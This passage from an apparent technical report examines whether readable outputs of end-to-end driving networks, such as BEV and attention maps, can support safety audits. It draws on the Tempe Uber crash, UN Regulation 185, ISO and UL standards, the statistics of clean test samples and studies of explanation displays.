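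Two other pieces of evidence are about what a different system would have done. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). Volvo simulated its factory-fitted emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so its results are optimistic.

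### The same log from a network with a side output

Suppose the car had instead used a network like PARA-Drive, whose planner takes a shared feature grid as input but none of the perception outputs, and had produced the same log. The log would still show that the sensors picked up the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and that the perception branch had enough information to mark an object.

The changes between the labels "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" would not explain why the car failed to brake. The planner would never have received those labels, so the changes could not have made it lose the pedestrian's earlier positions. Unstable features might have disturbed both the labels and the plan. The planner might also have been following the car's own steady speed, or have learned to brake for people only near painted stripes.

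These explanations require different repairs. After the crash, Uber changed its system to keep an object's history when the object is reclassified. In a network with a side output, the same repair could make the display steadier without changing the plan.

To find the cause, investigators would have to rerun the network with the raw sensor recordings, the exact software version, the ego status and anything the network had stored from earlier frames. They would also have to check that the rerun reproduced the recorded plans, because otherwise they would be testing a different system. They could then erase the woman from the sensor data, keep everything else fixed and compare the plans. If the plans stayed the same, the network had not been responding to her. If adding a crosswalk beneath her made the car brake, the network's response to people depended on crosswalk markings.

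For the Tempe crash, this edit would have had to change the lidar and radar data as well as the images. The woman becomes visible in the recorded video only about two seconds before the impact, long after radar had detected her.

### What developers say about their systems

Outsiders can't inspect the connections inside a commercial driving network, so an auditor has to start from the developer's description of them. In accounts from 2025 and 2026, developers describe different roles for readable outputs.

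*Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*, a December 2025 post by Waymo, describes a driving model whose components exchange learned vectors and can be trained together. The model also produces readable, structured representations, such as objects and road elements. According to Waymo, these representations are used in development and allow additional safety checks while the car drives, and a separate validation layer examines the paths the model generates.

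In a conference talk and a post in October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, described a network that turns camera images into control commands. He said the network can also produce interpretable outputs, such as a 3D map of occupied space and descriptions in words, and presented them as an answer to the worry that such a network is hard to debug. This establishes that the outputs have a role in development, but not that altering the occupancy map would change the control commands.

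At the CES trade show in January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a car with two driving systems, an end-to-end model and a conventional system that is easier to trace. A third component decides which one to rely on in a given situation. The conventional system's object list could explain a manoeuvre only while that system is in control, so a log would have to record which system was driving.

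These statements describe how the systems are designed, but an audit would need measurements. Each company could alter the readable outputs in a running system while leaving the sensor data unchanged, then report how often the plan changed and by how much. None of the three appears to have published such a test for a deployed car.

### What regulations and standards require

The new international rules for driverless vehicles rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A UN forum approved the rules in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They consist of two texts that share a technical basis. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a post on the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries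 that apply it, while the Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to turn into law.

The binding text, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force in late 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries that are party to the underlying agreement on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

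It covers systems that can perform the entire driving task under defined conditions, even if a driver must take over at other times. It excludes systems that a driver must supervise constantly, including some end-to-end networks already on the road.

A manufacturer will have to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Inside Global Tech, it will do this mainly through a safety management system and a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. A session record on GlobalAutoRegs, the regulatory tracking site behind *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), notes that the rules rely more on these, and on monitoring cars in service, than on strict pass/fail tests.

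Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes several paragraphs of the regulation. They require the manufacturer to define metrics and targets for how well its tests cover the intended conditions. They also require assessors to check the "coverage, consistency, and relevance" of the tests offered as evidence. Foretellix sells software for measuring test coverage, so it has an interest in stressing these requirements.

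None of the quoted paragraphs requires an explanation of individual plans, and a manufacturer could support many claims with behavioural tests alone. But if it offers BEV maps as evidence that its car responds to pedestrians, the check for relevance matters, because an assessor could reasonably ask whether the planner uses the maps.

#### Recorded data

The regulation also covers the data a car must store. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* explains that investigators can use these data to learn when control passed between the system and a person, whether the system began a fallback procedure, and when it braked or signalled. They can then reconstruct what the car did, but not why it did so.

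According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group on data recording agreed to mark the visual images requirement in its table as mandatory. Images are valuable because investigators can edit them and rerun the network, as long as the recording also preserves the network's other inputs.

In February 2026, the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom submitted a proposal on recording "detected objects" (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for amendments to ECE/TRANS/WP.29/GRVA/2026/2*, 2026). Such a record would have captured the changing classifications in the Tempe crash. In a car whose object list is only a side output, the record would be evidence only about perception, but investigators could easily mistake it for the planner's input.

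#### Binding rules and voluntary standards

The EU has binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles. The rules, published on EUR-Lex, cover the manufacturer's safety management, the assessment of its safety concept and validation results, and the data it must report from cars in use. Several other documents guide the industry but are not legally binding by themselves.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Main demands |
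|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Expected to take effect in January 2027, then binding where countries apply it | Safety case, safety management, test coverage, recorded data, monitoring in service |
| UN Global Technical Regulation | Template for national law | Similar technical content |
| UN guidance document | Explanatory | No new obligations |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | Binding | Safety management, validation results, reports on cars in use |
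| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Search for conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour, tests, monitoring after release |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Safety argument for AI components and the data behind them |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Safety case with independent assessment |

The UN guidance document explains how to apply the rules "without introducing new obligations", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026). The guidance's advice about good evidence is therefore a recommendation, even where it interprets a binding requirement. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a version for the forum's November 2026 session.

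ISO 21448 deals with hazards that occur even though nothing has broken. In the Tempe crash, for example, the driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. A manufacturer that claims to follow the standard has to look for situations that could trigger unsafe behaviour, including ones it did not know about at the start. An attention map may suggest such a situation, but the standard does not require any particular display.

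ISO/PAS 8800 applies specifically to AI in road vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs lists the specification's nine properties for data, including representativeness, traceability and the independence of datasets. Independence matters for BEV maps because some streets in nuScenes and NAVSIM appear in both the training and test data. A map score from such data would only weakly support a claim about new streets.

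UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, gives the most detailed guidance on what a safety case should contain. It distinguishes mandatory, required and recommended items, so if a manufacturer has left an item out, an auditor has to check which kind it is. It leaves the choice of technology to the developer and doesn't prescribe BEV maps or attention maps as explanations.

### Which audit claims can the outputs support?

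The evidence an auditor needs depends on the exact wording of the claim. For the pedestrian at the crossing, each method can show the following:

| Claim | BEV map | Attention map | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian was represented | Good evidence if the map shows her and context alone could not have produced her | Weak evidence, since a bright patch may contain other information | Erasing her from the image shows whether the features respond to her |
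| The planner had access to her | Only if the planner reads the map or the queries behind it | Yes, if the weights belong to the planner's own queries and her features are identifiable | A change in the plan shows access, but no change leaves it open |
| The plan responded to her | No, unless the planner has no other source of information | No | Yes for that scene, if different ways of removing her agree |
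| The response was adequate | An accurate map helps to check distances | No | Only if the test also checks the new plan or lets the car drive |
| No shortcut is present | No | It may reveal one but cannot rule one out | It can exclude tested shortcuts in tested scenes and limit how common they are |
| A separate check would have stopped the car | Yes, if this map is the check's input and its rule is known | No | Yes, by altering the check's input and running the check |

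These entries hold only if the engineers recorded the outputs correctly. If the map head runs once a second and the planner ten times a second, a stored map may be almost a second older than the plan stored with it. At 50 km/h, a car travels nearly 14 metres in a second, so the log needs separate timestamps for the map and the plan.

An attention map trained to match human labels needs an additional warning. Showing it to an auditor as evidence of sound reasoning would use the same labels twice, once to train the map and again as evidence.

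Interventions take more effort than looking at a display, but they don't always need much computing power. Guo and colleagues ran CADET, which removes one detected object at a time, on a single graphics processor with 16 GB of memory. However, CADET requires access to the planner's internal queries, and an outside auditor would have to negotiate that access with the developer.

### What do 3,000 clean frames prove?

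Suppose an auditor tests whether the plan responds to the road users shown on the map. In each frame, the auditor removes the most relevant road user from the planner's input, checks whether the plan changes as it should, and counts the frame as a mismatch if it doesn't. The auditor tests 3,000 frames and finds no mismatches.

If the true rate of mismatches is *p*, the probability of finding none in *n* independent frames is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

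(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

A quick approximation is 3/*n*. Mismatches could still affect up to about 0.1% of frames. For a planner that produces ten plans a second, or 36,000 an hour, this limit allows about 36 mismatches an hour.

Most mismatches might be harmless, because a new plan replaces each faulty one after a tenth of a second. The danger comes from several mismatches in a row, which are likely because successive frames show nearly the same scene. For the same reason, the calculation fails if the auditor takes the frames from continuous video. At ten frames a second, 3,000 frames cover only five minutes. If those five minutes contain 20 distinct situations, the frames are closer to 20 independent tests than to 3,000, and the limit rises to 14% of situations.

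The limit also applies only to the mix of scenes in the sample. If 30 of the 3,000 frames show a pedestrian stepping into the road, finding no mismatches in those frames is still consistent with a mismatch rate of up to 9.5% in that situation, even if all 30 are independent. A better plan would be to choose the situations that matter and set a sample size for each. Reaching the 0.1% limit for pedestrians stepping into the road would take about 3,000 independent examples.

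Imperfect tests weaken the result further. If the auditor's method catches only half of the mismatches, the limit doubles to 0.2%, or 72 mismatches an hour. Adding more frames of the same kind doesn't help if none of them contains the target-point shortcut or another cue that the auditor should have tested.

Repeated trips along one route can prove little about safety. Uber's test vehicles had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Even 50,000 independent trips without a given failure would not rule out that failure happening about once in every 17,000 trips. Many of Uber's trips may also never have involved a person crossing in the dark away from a crosswalk.

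### Do the displays help people predict failures?

A display could also be useful if it helped a passenger, safety driver or auditor anticipate the car's mistakes. Researchers could test this by showing people a driving scene with or without the display, asking what the car will do next, and comparing their answers with what it does. Most studies of driving displays have instead measured trust, comfort or awareness of the scene.

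Colley and colleagues (2021) studied the closest equivalent to the maps discussed here, in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load in Highly Automated Vehicles*. In two online experiments with 32 and 41 participants, they overlaid the car's classification of the scene on the view of the road. The overlay improved people's awareness of the situation without demanding much mental effort. This is useful for someone who may have to take over, but the overlay doesn't show whether the car's planner will respond to what the car has detected.

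People may also judge a car's driving by its explanations. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), Kaufman and colleagues showed 232 participants simulated drives and introduced errors into the car's explanations. Participants rated the car's driving ability lower when the explanations contained errors, although the driving was identical. If a car's explanations come from a side output, a mistake in them may be weak evidence about its driving. A polished explanation could also make poor driving look better, although this experiment does not establish that.

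*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza et al., 2024) tested 39 people in a driving simulator and varied how specific the spoken explanations were. Passengers felt safer with specific explanations when the perception system made few errors, and became more anxious when the explanations revealed many. Passengers evidently notice and react to visible errors, but their reactions would be useful in an audit only to the extent that those errors predict dangerous plans.

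In *Do Explanations Make VQA Models More Predictable to a Human?* (2018), Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested whether people could predict the answers and failures of a network that answers questions about images, a different task from driving. The existing explanations they tested did not help. Participants improved when they could practise and learn from the network's actual answers, without seeing its internal workings.

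This result may not carry over to driving, where a map gives the position and movement of objects that a person could otherwise miss. But it suggests a strong baseline for any study of driving displays. One group could see the attention or BEV maps while another spends the same time watching the car drive and learning where it fails. If the second group predicts failures better, safety drivers' training time would be better spent watching the car than studying the maps.

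### Reasons to keep the displays

Debugging is the best-supported use of these outputs, because a clue can help an engineer even if it proves nothing. Motzkus and Bernhard describe the usual alternative as repeatedly collecting data and retraining, guided mainly by best guesses. A map that omits a pedestrian at least gives the engineer a specific guess to test with a probe.

The displays can also help engineers sort large numbers of incidents. Suppose a fleet reports 500 cases of sudden braking, and in 200 of them the BEV map shows an object ahead but the raw images show an empty road. Engineers could examine perception first in those 200 cases, and might start with the ego status, the navigation input or the planner in the other 300. They could then check the sorting by rerunning a sample from each group with altered inputs.

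A contradiction between the map and the planned path is useful even if the planner doesn't use the map. If the path runs through cells marked as a pedestrian, either the map or the plan is probably wrong, and a separate check could slow the car or save the recording. To evaluate this check, the developer needs to know how often it catches dangerous plans and how often it interrupts safe ones.

Checking the planner against the map is less reliable if the two share features, because one error can affect both. If the planner ignores 1% of pedestrians and the map misses 2%, both would fail for 0.02% of pedestrians if the failures were independent. But if the map misses half of the pedestrians that the planner ignores, both fail for 0.5%, which is 25 times as many. A developer can measure this overlap by collecting cases in which the plan fails and counting how often the map fails too. A check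 that uses a different sensor or a separately trained network may reduce the overlap, though the planner and the check could still fail on the same unfamiliar object.
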